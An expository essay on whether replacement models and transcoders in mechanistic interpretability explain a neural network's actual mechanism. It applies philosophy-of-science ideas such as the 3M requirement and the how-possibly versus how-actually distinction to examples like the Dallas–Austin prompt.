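# Do replacement models describe a neural network's actual mechanism?

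## Explaining a neural network by studying a simpler stand-in

A neural network is a large mathematical function whose numerical settings, called weights, are learned in training rather than chosen by an engineer. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained network gets from its input to its output. Researchers often train a simpler system, called a surrogate, to imitate the network or part of it, study how the surrogate works, and present the findings as an account of the network itself. One prominent kind of surrogate is the replacement model, in which components that are easier to interpret replace some of the network's own. Philosophers of science have long debated the general question of when a model that reproduces what a system does also explains how the system does it.

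A replacement model can match a network's outputs without using the same mechanism. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note from the AI company Anthropic, illustrates this with sorting algorithms. Suppose two programs sort the list 3, 1, 4, 2. Insertion sort takes the numbers one at a time and puts each in its place among those already sorted, so just before the last step its memory holds 1, 3, 4, 2. Merge sort cuts the list in half, sorts each half, and then merges them by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front numbers. Just before the merge, its memory holds 1, 3, 2, 4. Both programs return the same sorted list for this and every other input, so nobody could tell from the outputs which one is running.

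Changing the memory partway through would reveal the difference between insertion sort and merge sort. If someone overwrites the last number in memory with a 0 just before the final step, insertion sort still returns an ordered list (0, 1, 3, 4). Merge sort returns 1, 2, 0, 3 because it relies on each half already being in order.

A surrogate might compute the same outputs as a neural network in a different way, just as merge sort and insertion sort produce the same sorted list by different steps. But Olah argues that two sorting programs whose memory had to match after every step would probably have to be the same program. Researchers hold some surrogates to a similar standard by training them to match the network at each layer. Olah thinks this limits how much a surrogate's mechanism can differ from the network's. The two can still differ, and he builds a small example in which they do.

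Guessing a network's method from its task is no safer. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review of the field, cites a small network that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. A person might do such sums with simple carries, but the network learned a strategy based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect.

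### Phenomenon, mechanism and explanation

In philosophy, a phenomenon is the event, behaviour or condition that someone wants to explain. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) follows the philosophical literature in defining a mechanism as entities and their activities, organised so that they produce or maintain the phenomenon. The organisation matters as much as the parts, since a clock's gears can't keep time unless they are put together in the right way.

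The phenomenon to be explained in a language network can be quite small. For example, given the words "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", the network continues with "Austin". At least two mechanisms could produce this answer. The network might first identify Texas as the state containing Dallas and then find the capital of Texas, or it might store Dallas and Austin as a pair and not use Texas at all.

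Describing a phenomenon, predicting it and explaining it are different achievements. The ideal gas law describes how the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas vary together, without mentioning the molecular collisions that cause this. Prediction needs only a reliable sign, such as a falling barometer before a storm, even though holding the barometer's needle still would not stop the storm. A mechanistic explanation has to identify the parts that produce the phenomenon and what they do, so it can be used to work out what would happen if someone changed one of them.

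A surrogate that produces "Austin" whenever the network does predicts the network well on prompts of that kind, but whether it explains the network depends on the surrogate's internal workings. The philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver set a demanding standard, the 3M requirement, under which a model's variables must correspond to components of the mechanism and its dependencies to causal relations among those components. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) make a related distinction in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatory faithfulness to the extent that its intermediate values match the network's own, layer by layer.

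### The parts of a transformer

Most of the networks at issue are transformers, the standard architecture for large language models. A transformer splits text into a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). It passes these vectors through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3), then converts the final vector at a position into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The tokens with the highest scores are the most likely to come next.

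The vector that travels up through the layers at each token position is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and all the layers communicate through it. Each layer contains an attention block followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Each block reads from the stream and adds its result back in, so that at every position

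stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention output + MLP output.

The stream is therefore the sum of the token's original vector and everything the layers have added so far. It may have hundreds of dimensions in small networks and tens of thousands in large ones.

Attention moves information between token positions. Each attention block has several heads that work in parallel, and each head does two separable jobs. It computes an attention pattern, a set of weights that determine how much the current position takes from each earlier one, and it copies information across in those proportions. In the Dallas prompt, the network must produce its answer at the last word, "in", and information about Dallas can reach that position only through attention.

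The MLP works on one position at a time, and it consists of neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and applies a nonlinear function to it. The simplest such function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(x) = max(0, x). The result is the neuron's activation. The neuron then adds a fixed vector of its own to the stream, scaled by the activation. In symbols, if x is the stream's vector, neuron k has the activation

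a_k = ReLU(w_k · x + b_k),

and the MLP's output is the sum of a_k v_k over all its neurons. Here w_k is the direction that the neuron reads, v_k the direction that it writes, and b_k a constant that shifts the point at which it switches on. Many newer networks use smoother functions than the ReLU, but the layout is similar. A single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. If the neurons only added things up, the whole MLP would collapse into one linear map, which is easy to analyse. Because of the cut-off, different neurons are at work on different inputs.

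### Why researchers replace neurons with learned features

Many neurons are hard to use in a mechanistic explanation because they are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. If a neuron responds to legal Latin, prime numbers and the word "of", knowing that it was active explains very little. Neurons would otherwise be natural parts for such an explanation, since they are real components of the network and anyone with access to it can look up their inputs and outputs. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, an online essay, traces the modern discussion of polysemantic neurons to studies of vision networks: Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that single neurons seemed no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons, and Mu and Andreas found in 2020 that a substantial fraction of neurons fired on seemingly unrelated concepts.

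Polysemanticity has been observed in neural networks, and superposition is a hypothesis about its cause. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) use the term for a network that represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions. The network does this by giving the properties directions that are not quite at right angles, which works well only when the properties are sparse, meaning that few of them are present at once. They trained a tiny network to compress five properties into two numbers and then recover them. The network kept only the two most important properties when the properties were usually present, but represented more than two when they were usually absent.

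Suppose five properties are each assigned a direction, spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. If only the first property is present, with strength 1, the reading along its own direction is 1. The readings along the two neighbouring directions are 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees), and those along the two far directions are −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and applying a ReLU leaves 0.69 for the first property and zero for the others. But if both neighbours are present and the first property is absent, the reading along the first direction is 0.62. After the subtraction, 0.31 remains, falsely indicating that the first property is present. The scheme is therefore useful only if such coincidences are rare. A layer that stores properties this way spreads each property over many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many properties, which makes the neurons polysemantic.

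It is less certain how much superposition occurs in large networks. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear which results from their toy networks would generalise to real ones, and in 2025 Sharkey and colleagues still considered it unsettled whether the superposition hypothesis is fundamentally valid or merely useful.

If it is roughly right, the natural remedy is to learn a better set of units. Researchers train an auxiliary network with many units on the network's internal values and penalise it for having more than a few units active at once, hoping that each unit will come to respond to one recognisable property. Each learned unit is called a feature. Many papers also use "feature" for the property in the input that the unit responds to, and Williams and colleagues complain about this ambiguity. A transcoder is an auxiliary network of this kind that learns to reproduce an MLP's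 output from the MLP's input. Replacement models use transcoders in place of the MLPs.

Some researchers dispute that the neurons need to be replaced. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available network from Meta, on sentences in which a verb must agree with its subject ("The parents are"). They ranked the neurons by estimated influence on the choice between the singular and the plural verb, kept the top ones, and set the rest to their average activation. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve the behaviour almost completely. They needed about as many units with sparse autoencoders, relatives of the transcoder that learn features for the values at a single point in the network. They argue that earlier comparisons favoured learned features partly because those comparisons used the vectors that the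 MLP writes to the stream instead of the neurons' activations. Using those vectors was enough on its own to make the circuits about a hundred times larger.

The sentences in this test follow rigid templates, and a short list of neurons is not necessarily interpretable. But the same researchers also studied prompts like the Dallas one and found small sets of neurons for single steps, such as the one from a city to its state. They could change the network's answer by altering these neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders: Many Transcoder Features Are Neurons in Disguise* (2026) applies the argument directly to transcoders.

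The dispute matters because neurons have the advantage of being part of the network. Learned features belong to a separate model that researchers train afterwards, and they may not correspond to anything in the network.

### Access to every weight

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built a replacement model for an 18-layer language network. On prompts that the network got right with less than 80% confidence, the replacement's top choice for the next token matched the network's half the time. Adding corrections specific to one prompt makes the match on that prompt exact, but the researchers warn that the two may still use different mechanisms.

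Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several smaller organisations, describe what the method shows for the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2-2B, a small network from Google. Features for Texas became active first, followed by features that promote the word "Austin", but there were also shortcut paths directly from Dallas to Austin. So the surrogate contains both candidate mechanisms. Gemma may work that way too, or the surrogate may reach "Austin" by a different route. Any surrogate raises the same doubt about whether it describes the network's actual mechanism or only a possible one.

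Neuroscientists have to explain the brain using partial recordings and blunt interventions. Researchers who study an artificial network, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, know every weight, make exact observations, can repeat any experiment perfectly, and can alter any value at any point in the computation. Even with this access, they still disagree about how to describe a network's mechanism.

One reason to study a simpler stand-in is that a complete list of a network's weights doesn't explain how the network works. Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares the weights to a compiled program, which contains the machine instructions but not the programmer's variable names. An engineer with the compiled file has the entire program, but to understand it she still has to divide the computer's memory into variables and work out what each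 one represents. A network's activations correspond to that memory, and if neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things, the obvious choice of treating each neuron as a variable is wrong.

Researchers also cannot check a surrogate by comparing its weights with the network's, because different weights can compute exactly the same function. Olah notes in his later piece that reordering the neurons does not change a network's behaviour, and neither does doubling a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias while halving its output weights. In any case, a transcoder usually has a different number of units from the MLP it replaces.

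The remaining option is experiment, where full access to the network helps most. Researchers can change something in the network, make the matching change in the surrogate, and see whether the two respond alike. Overwriting the last number separates the two sorting programs in a similar way, but that test works because both programs keep their list in the same place, so the same change can be made in each. A feature has no such location in the network. When Ameisen and colleagues test a feature, they shift the network's internal values along the direction that belongs to it. The result is evidence about a part of the network only if the network itself uses that direction as a unit, which has to be shown separately.

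## The requirement that a model map onto the mechanism

The 3M requirement sets out what someone would have to show before offering a model as an explanation. The name is short for "model-to-mechanism mapping". Kaplan (2011), in *Explanation and description in computational neuroscience*, and Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, had models of the brain in mind, and they opposed the idea that a model explains a phenomenon once it predicts it accurately. The requirement has two clauses:

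- (a) The variables in the model stand for things in the mechanism: its components, what they do, their properties, or the way they are organised.
- (b) Where one variable in the model depends on another, a causal relation holds between the corresponding parts of the mechanism.

A model whose variables all stand for real things can still fail clause (b). Multiplying the length of a flagpole's shadow by the tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon reliably gives the pole's height. All three quantities are real, but the formula makes the height depend on the shadow, when in fact the shadow depends on the height. Sawing a metre off the pole shortens the shadow, while covering part of the shadow doesn't change the pole. Nolen (2013), in *In Defense of Dynamical Explanation*, lists this among the examples that Kaplan and Craver use to separate prediction from explanation. She doubts that such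 simple cases settle much about the complex predictive models that scientists build. But a more complicated formula could also get the direction of dependence wrong.

The two papers word the requirement differently. Kaplan holds that a model explains a phenomenon "to the extent that" the correspondence holds, so explanation is a matter of degree, and he requires only that at least one variable or dependency have a counterpart. The joint paper drops the qualifier and describes what is true of successful explanatory models. Read strictly, that version would disqualify a model for containing a single constant that stands for nothing and only helps fit a curve. But Kaplan and Craver also speak of a "plausible mapping" and allow that a model has some explanatory force if it reveals a mechanism's causal structure "however dimly". The graded reading is probably closer to what they meant.

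### Two models without a mechanism

Both of the following models fit their data well. The difference-of-Gaussians model describes how certain cells in the visual system, such as the ganglion cells that carry signals from the eye to the brain, respond to light. Each cell responds to light in one small patch of the visual field, its receptive field. In many of these cells, light in the middle of the patch raises the firing rate and light in the surrounding ring lowers it. The model reproduces this pattern by subtracting a low, wide bell curve from a tall, narrow one. The cell's sensitivity to light at distance r from the centre is

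S(r) = K_c exp(−(r/r_c)²) − K_s exp(−(r/r_s)²),

where K_c and K_s are the heights of the centre and surround curves and r_c and r_s are their widths. With heights of 10 and 1 and widths of 1 and 3, the sensitivity is 9 at the centre and about −0.46 at a distance of 2, so light excites the cell in the middle and inhibits it further out.

The wide curve is the clearest example of a term with no counterpart. Researchers choose K_s and r_s to fit recordings from the cell, and the equation doesn't identify the cells that do the inhibiting. In the retina, horizontal cells (which act near the light receptors) and amacrine cells (which act nearer the ganglion cells) can both contribute to the surround, and K_s combines their contributions. The equation would fit equally well if all the inhibition came from horizontal cells or all of it from amacrine cells, so it can't predict what would happen if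 a drug blocked one of them. A model with a separate term for each type of cell could predict this, even if it fitted the recordings no better.

The Haken–Kelso–Bunz model describes how people coordinate rhythmic movements of two fingers. In one experiment, Kelso, Scholz and Schoner (1988) had people move their index fingers to the beat of a metronome, starting either in phase, with the fingers moving towards and away from each other, or in anti-phase, with the fingers moving in parallel. People who start in anti-phase and gradually speed up tend to switch abruptly to the in-phase pattern, while people who start in phase stay there. The model, first published in 1985, is probably the most extensively tested quantitative model of human movement, according to *Movement coordination* (2009), a reference article.

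Its main variable is the relative phase φ, which measures how far one finger is ahead of the other in its cycle. It is 0 when the fingers are in phase and 180 degrees when they are in anti-phase. In the model, φ changes at the rate

dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ,

where a and b are positive constants. Near anti-phase, a small deviation changes at a rate of (a − 4b) times its own size. If a is 1 and b is 0.5, the rate is −1 times the deviation, so the deviation dies away and the fingers stay in anti-phase. If b falls to 0.2, the rate is +0.2 times the deviation, which grows until the fingers are in phase. Near the in-phase pattern, deviations always die away. The model therefore gives the right switch in the right direction, on the assumption that b falls relative to a as the fingers speed up.

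None of these quantities represents a part of the system that moves the fingers. The relative phase is a relation between two movements, so it belongs to the behaviour that needs explaining. Zanone and Kelso (1992), in *Evolution of Behavioral Attractors With Learning*, call it a collective variable, one of the few quantities needed to characterise a pattern that many parts produce together. The constants a and b set how strongly the movement is drawn to each pattern, but they don't correspond to any nerve, muscle or brain region. Kaplan and Craver conclude that models like this redescribe the phenomenon. According to Nolen, they call the result a "mathematical biography" of the system.

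The same equation could become part of a mechanistic explanation if researchers found out what a and b correspond to in the mechanism. Later experiments recorded brain activity that changes pattern when the fingers do, and theorists derived the finger equation from a model of neural activity. Gervais (2015), in *Mechanistic and non-mechanistic varieties of dynamical models in cognitive science*, argues that adding commitments about the underlying mechanism can upgrade such a model without taking away its power to predict. He also thinks, as do Nolen and Ross (2015), that models without these commitments can explain, but Kaplan and Craver think they cannot.

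### Abstract, idealized and partial models

A model can meet this requirement without being complete or perfectly accurate. An abstract model leaves things out, and an idealized model describes some things inaccurately. A circuit diagram that omits the colour of the wires is abstract, and one that treats the wires as having no electrical resistance is idealized. Either diagram can explain why a lamp lights, as long as its battery, switch and lamp correspond to real ones connected in the same way.

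Philosophers disagree about how much detail a model should include. Kaplan thinks that, other things being equal, more detail about the mechanism makes a model better. He accepts idealization mainly where a full model would be too hard to compute or where the facts are unknown. Critics have taken this to mean that the best model is the most detailed one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver rejects that reading and points out that an ideally complete explanation would often be very unwieldy. Only relevant details can help, however. Nolen reports the argument that irrelevant details make an explanation worse but leave a model's predictions just as accurate.

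Kaplan's "to the extent that" also allows models in which only some of the variables have counterparts. This matters for transcoders, which often have many thousands of features. Nobody would expect every feature to correspond to something in the network, but on the graded reading a transcoder could still explain part of what an MLP does. A researcher would need to know which part, though. If a third of the features had counterparts and nobody knew which third, an explanation that used five features would be hard to trust.

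Kaplan presents the requirement as an ideal to guide how scientists build and improve models, though some philosophers treat it as a condition that every explanatory model must meet. Others have adapted it; Cao and Yamins (2021), for example, extend it in *Explanatory models in neuroscience* to artificial networks that serve as models of the brain. With replacement models, the artificial network is instead the thing being explained.

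### The two clauses applied to a transcoder

A transcoder has a simple enough form that each of its parts can be held up against the two clauses. This goes beyond what Kaplan and Craver wrote, since their examples come from neuroscience. In its simplest version, a transcoder looks like an MLP with different units. If x is the stream's vector, feature i has the activation

f_i = ReLU(r_i · x + c_i),

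and the transcoder's output is the sum of f_i d_i over all the features, plus a constant vector in most versions. Here r_i is the direction that the feature reads, d_i is the direction that it writes, and c_i is a constant. An attribution graph, which maps the influence of features on one another for a single prompt, joins features by edges. If the influence passes straight through the stream at one token position, the edge from feature i to a later feature j has the size f_i (d_i · r_j). For instance, if the first feature has an activation of 3 and d_i · r_j is 0.5, the first feature adds 1.5 to the input of the second.

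The transcoder's input and target output correspond to the network by design, because they are the vectors that enter and leave the real MLP. It is an open question whether anything in between also corresponds to the network, and each part needs its own evidence.

| Part of the transcoder | Clause | Candidate counterpart in the network | What would show the correspondence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature activation | (a) | The joint activity of one neuron, or a fixed group of neurons, in the MLP | The two rise and fall together on new text, and setting the neurons' activity has the same later effects as setting the feature |
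| Read direction | (b), from the stream to the feature | The pattern in the stream that drives those neurons | Shifting the stream along this direction changes their joint activity by the predicted amount, and shifting it at right angles does not |
| Write direction | (b), from the feature to the stream | The vector that those neurons together add to the stream | Silencing the neurons removes this vector from the MLP's output and little else |
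| Edge | (b), from one feature to another | The causal influence of one group of neurons on a later group | Changing the earlier group changes the later one by the amount the edge predicts, with other routes held fixed |

The activation belongs under clause (a) because it varies from one input to the next. The read and write directions are fixed after training. The table puts them under clause (b) because they determine how the activation depends on the stream and how the output depends on the activation.

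The Dallas prompt shows how a model can satisfy one clause and fail another. Suppose that a transcoder for Gemma has a feature that activates when the text concerns Texas, and that an edge runs from it to a feature promoting "Austin". The Texas feature would fail clause (a) if nothing in Gemma's MLP worked as a unit for Texas. For example, a dozen neurons might each respond to a different fact about Dallas, and the transcoder might have combined their effects into one feature, as K_s combines the effects of different retinal cells.

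The edge could be wrong even if the Texas feature had a counterpart in Gemma. Gemma might have neurons that represent Texas but don't affect the later layers, which get "Austin" directly from "Dallas". The activity of those neurons would then reliably predict the answer without helping to produce it. Observing them on more prompts would not reveal the mistake if they were active every time, but silencing them would, because the network would still answer "Austin".

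The case of the dozen neurons is not clear-cut, because it depends on what counts as part of a network. Later layers receive only the sum of what the neurons add to the residual stream. If those layers respond to the sum as a single quantity, it has a causal role of its own and could reasonably be counted as a component.

### What counts as a part of a network

Philosophers who apply mechanistic explanation to AI have not agreed that the parts of a network's mechanism are its neurons. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (XAI is explainable AI), describes a network as a set of entities, such as neurons, filters, circuits and features, that perform activities, such as switching on when their input passes a threshold. Like many interpretability researchers, he thinks single neurons are seldom good units for human understanding. He leaves open exactly how a mathematical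 structure can be an entity in a mechanism, and assumes for his argument that neurons are abstractions of parts of the physical hardware.

Rabiza takes his method from the study of living things. Scientists split a system's behaviour into simpler operations (decomposition), find the part that performs each operation (localization), and sometimes build a model from the results to test whether the parts together would produce the phenomenon (recomposition). Training a transcoder resembles decomposition, since it divides an MLP's computation among features. Building a replacement model resembles recomposition. Neither accomplishes localization, the step to which the 3M requirement applies. Rabiza notes that scientists often infer a component before anyone has observed it, so a feature with no known location is not automatically suspect. But it remains a hypothesis until someone finds evidence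 of what performs its role.

Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one correct set of parts to find. They compare networks with living things, in which biologists study organs, cells and molecules without supposing that only one of these is real. A neuron's firing may be a simple step in one mechanism and the product of another, in which ion channels open and close. Learned features also come at different levels of detail. Depending on the auxiliary network's settings, researchers may get many fine features or fewer, coarser ones. Many see this "feature splitting" as a sign that they have not yet found the true features. Williams and colleagues think both sets could be useful, and would judge each by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

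The 3M requirement doesn't rule this out. A coarse feature for Texas and finer features for its cities and its politics could all satisfy clause (a) if the finer features' counterparts in the network were parts of the coarse feature's counterpart, as cells are parts of an organ. A researcher who chose the coarse set would still have to show that something in the network corresponded to it.

Williams and colleagues also distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the internal state that carries information, from its content, what that information is about. Clause (a) is about vehicles. When researchers label a feature "Texas" because it is active on passages about Texas, they propose a content for it. The label may be accurate even if no single state in the network carries that content, because the feature belongs to the transcoder.

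Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more optimistic that there is a definite target for explanations to match. They hold that a trained network contains an implicit explanation of its own behaviour, which consists of the computations it performs over its learned representations. They call this the ur-explanation and argue that it is unique. A researcher's explanation has explanatory faithfulness to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation. An explanation that gets the mechanism wrong could still have behavioural faithfulness, which requires only that its outputs match the network's.

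Their formal definition, which compares intermediate values layer by layer over some set of inputs D, is less demanding than the idea behind it. A replacement model whose transcoders reproduced their MLPs' outputs exactly on every input in D would match the network at every layer and score perfectly, whatever its features were, because the definition does not cover the steps inside an MLP, where the features are. Two transcoders with quite different features could therefore both score perfectly for the same MLP, and the score would give no reason to prefer either set. The definition also covers only inputs from D, while a causal claim concerns what would happen after a change, and silencing a group of neurons may put the network in a state that no input in D produces.

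## Possible and actual mechanisms, sketches and schemas

An account of a mechanism can be wrong or incomplete, and either fault can occur without the other. Biologists produced an example of each in the early 1950s while trying to work out how cells build proteins, which are chains of amino acids joined in a particular order. In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram showing what supplied the energy for the joining and where in the cell it took place, but the diagram had no step that put the amino acids in order. James Watson's 1954 proposal included such a step. He adapted an idea from the physicist George Gamow and suggested that RNA, a molecule related to DNA, has a row of holes whose shapes depend on the surrounding chemical units, called bases. Each amino acid would fall into a hole that fitted it and then bond to its neighbours.

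Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, call Zamecnik's diagram of protein synthesis an incomplete sketch, though it was right about the energy and the site. Watson's account supplied the missing step by proposing that holes in RNA put the amino acids in order, which agreed with the evidence that RNA was involved. But these holes do not exist. Most of a cell's RNA is in its ribosomes, and researchers found that ribosomal RNA was very similar even in species with very different DNA. Such similar RNA could not have had holes varied enough to order the amino acids of so many different proteins.

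Philosophers use separate scales for these two faults. They rank accounts from how-possibly through how-plausibly to how-actually by how well supported they are, and from sketch through schema to complete description by how much of the mechanism they cover. Povich's *Mechanistic Explanation in Psychology* gives the clearest reason to keep the scales separate. Turning a how-possibly account into a how-actually one requires testing it but not necessarily changing it, whereas turning a sketch into a schema requires filling in what was missing.

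### From how-possibly to how-actually

Craver (2006), in *When mechanistic models explain*, describes a how-possibly model as a loosely constrained conjecture about the mechanism. It shows how some set of parts could be organised to produce the phenomenon, but the modeller may not know whether those parts exist. A how-plausibly model is more or less consistent with what scientists know about the parts, their activities and their organisation. A how-actually model describes the real parts and activities that produce the phenomenon.

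One of Craver's examples is a slide rule, which multiplies numbers by adding lengths. To multiply 2 by 3, the user slides two sticks along each other until a length of log 2 is followed by a length of log 3, and the total length is log 6. The answer is right, but most people don't multiply that way. A psychologist's explanation of human multiplication has to fit what is known about how the brain works as well as give the right products.

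Craver sometimes combines the two scales. He puts how-plausibly models "between how-possibly and ideal explanations", and by "ideal" he means complete. This suggests that an account becomes better supported as it becomes more complete, but the protein case shows that this isn't always so.

Definitions of "how-actually", the top of the support scale, also differ. In Craver's wording, a how-actually model describes the mechanism that in fact produces the phenomenon, whereas in Povich's it describes the mechanism that "we have the most evidence to believe" is responsible. Suppose someone correctly guesses, without evidence, that Gemma first identifies Texas and then finds its capital. On Craver's wording her account is already how-actually, though nobody is justified in calling it that, while on Povich's it stays how-possibly until someone tests it. Povich's wording also has a problem, since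 the best supported of several bad accounts might qualify. It is safest to require both truth and evidence against the rival accounts, although researchers can check only the evidence.

What would such evidence look like? Craver offers a checklist for telling real parts from useful fictions, which he calls preliminary:

- The part has a stable cluster of properties.
- Researchers can detect it by several independent methods.
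- They can use it to change other things in the mechanism.
- It exists under the conditions relevant to the explanation, and not only in contrived laboratory ones.
- It makes a difference to the phenomenon.

Craver had nerve cells in mind, but his list also applies fairly easily to artificial neural networks. A Texas feature would meet his criteria better if differently trained transcoders all found a similar feature, and if changing the network's activations along the feature's direction changed the answer. It would meet them less well if the answer changed only when researchers pushed the activations far beyond any value that ordinary text produces.

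He also wants a description of the phenomenon to cover more than ordinary behaviour. Two accounts can predict the same normal behaviour but disagree about what happens when something blocks the process, alters the background conditions or puts the system in a state it would never reach by itself. Merge sort and insertion sort differ in this way. The best evidence for one account over another therefore often comes from unusual conditions.

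### Two meanings of "how-possibly"

Craver calls an account "how-possibly" when it might be the actual explanation but has not yet been shown to be. In an older use, the phrase describes an explanation of how something that seemed impossible could have happened. In *Laws and Explanation in History* (1957), the philosopher William Dray discussed a baseball commentary in which a fielder catches a ball that was about to hit a fence high above his head. Listeners who know the height of the fence wonder how he could have done it. The explanation that he climbed a ladder to the scorekeeper's platform removes their reason for thinking the catch impossible. It doesn't show that the catch was bound to happen, or even likely, since he could have climbed the ladder and dropped the ball.

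The ladder story is also true, and the spectators watched it happen. So a how-possibly explanation in Dray's sense can be as well supported by evidence as any other. It differs from other explanations in the question it answers.

Patrick Forber, in *Confirmation and Explaining How Possible* (2010), accepted both uses in evolutionary biology. His global how-possibly explanations use idealized populations to show that a process such as natural selection could produce a certain type of result. His local ones concern a particular trait in a particular lineage and must be consistent with what biologists know about it. A local explanation can become a how-actually explanation if evidence favours it over its rivals, but a global one isn't a candidate because it doesn't describe a particular lineage.

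Tiger bush is vegetation that grows in bands separated by bare ground in some dry regions, and several computer simulations reproduce the pattern. In *How the Tiger Bush Got Its Stripes* (2014), Alisa Bokulich argues that whether a simulation explains how the stripes possibly or actually form depends on how abstractly one describes what is to be explained. A general account, on which plants help their near neighbours and compete for water with more distant ones, might be the actual explanation of why bands form at all, while the detailed models that agree with it remain only possible explanations.

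Philippe Verreault-Julien, in *How Could Models Possibly Provide How-Possibly Explanations?* (2019), distinguishes how-actually from how-possibly explanations by what they claim. A how-actually explanation has the form "p because q", and a how-possibly explanation has the form "it is possible that p because q". A model is evidence for a claim of one kind or the other. On this view, the claim of possibility also needs support, and even an argument that fully supports it may add no support to the claim of actuality.

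Both readings turn up in interpretability, sometimes for the same result. The scheme that lets five properties share two numbers shows that a network can represent more properties than it has dimensions, which is a full answer, in Dray's sense, to anyone who doubted it. That Gemma stores the names of states this way is still only a conjecture, and testing it means examining Gemma.

### Sketches, schemas and filler terms

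Machamer and colleagues define a mechanism schema as an abstract description of a type of mechanism that can be filled in with known parts and activities. Their example is Watson's later diagram of how genetic information flows from DNA to RNA to protein. The diagram leaves out most of the detail, but a biologist can explain what happens at each arrow. A mechanism sketch has gaps that nobody yet knows how to fill, though it can look like a schema on paper, since both may be a few words joined by arrows.

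They also warn against confusing how abstract a description is with how widely it applies. Some viruses store their genes as RNA, copy them into DNA and back into RNA, and then make protein. A diagram of that sequence is as abstract as Watson's but covers far fewer cases. An attribution graph could likewise be very abstract and still apply only to its one prompt.

Craver places schemas on a continuum between sketches and ideally complete descriptions. Phenomenological models, such as the finger-movement equation, are at the far sketch end because they are black boxes that contain nothing of the mechanism. He worries most about gaps hidden by filler terms. Verbs such as "activate", "inhibit", "encode", "process" and "represent" often mark a place in the mechanism without specifying what happens there. This is harmless when everyone knows the term is provisional, or when a science has a standard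 account to replace it, as biology does for the "coding" done by DNA. But people who forget that a filler term was provisional have what Craver calls an illusion of understanding. Diagrams make this mistake easy, since a box with a filler term in it looks just like a box that stands for a real component.

Attribution graphs are full of verbs like "promotes." When researchers write that the Texas feature "promotes" Austin, the verb has an exact meaning inside the replacement model, where multiplying one number by another raises the score for "Austin" by a definite amount. As a description of Gemma, the same verb may be a filler term. Something in the network raises that score, but "promotes" doesn't identify it until researchers find what corresponds to the feature. This gap can be hard to notice because the arithmetic in the replacement model is exact.

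### Which details make an account more complete

Craver thinks few if any explanations are ideally complete. In practice, people want an explanation that is complete enough for the question they asked, which he calls pragmatically complete. He adds that the relevance of a fact depends on the question, but is objective once the question has been asked.

Craver and Kaplan developed this into a norm in *Are More Details Better?* (2020). They hold that an explanation addresses a contrast, that is, why one thing happened rather than another. The complete mechanism for a contrast contains all and only the factors relevant to it. Other things being equal, adding relevant factors, but not irrelevant ones, gives a model more explanatory force.

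Which parts of a mechanism are relevant depends on the contrast being explained, as the Dallas prompt shows. If the question is why Gemma answers "Austin" rather than "Sacramento", the relevant parts are those that carry information about which state is meant, since both cities are state capitals. If the question is why it answers "Austin" rather than "Houston", the relevant parts are those that carry the information that the prompt asks for a capital, since both cities are in Texas. A graph with only Texas features could be nearly complete for the comparison with Sacramento but leave out almost everything relevant to the comparison with Houston. It therefore makes little sense to call an attribution graph 70 per cent complete without saying what it is meant to explain.

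Boone and Piccinini argue in *Mechanistic Abstraction* that even an ideally complete mechanistic explanation typically involves abstraction, because leaving things out is part of how one identifies the components and causal powers that matter. Machamer and colleagues observe that researchers in each field end their explanations at parts they treat as unproblematic. Molecular biologists in 1999, for example, stopped at molecules and chemical bonds and rarely went on to quantum mechanics. Interpretability researchers mostly stop at additions, multiplications and cut-offs, and don't follow the computation into the transistors. That seems right for a question about Austin, since the same arithmetic on different hardware would give much the same answer.

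Baetu (2015), in *The Completeness of Mechanistic Explanations*, notes that the usual accounts of completeness don't specify how to show that an explanation is complete. He proposes using mathematical simulation to test whether the described parts, properties and organisation are enough to produce the phenomenon. If the simulation fails, something is missing or misdescribed. If it succeeds, a mechanism of that kind could produce the phenomenon, but it may not be the one that actually does. A replacement model that runs and answers "Austin" passes roughly this kind of test.

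### More detail without more evidence

Suppose a researcher claims, without experimenting on the network, that Gemma finds Texas and then its capital. She then studies her transcoders more closely and reports the layer at which each feature becomes active, its activation to three decimal places and the size of every edge. Her account is now far more detailed, but all the new facts are about the transcoders. If Gemma actually stores Dallas and Austin as a pair and never uses Texas, those facts could all be accurate and her account of Gemma would be as wrong as before.

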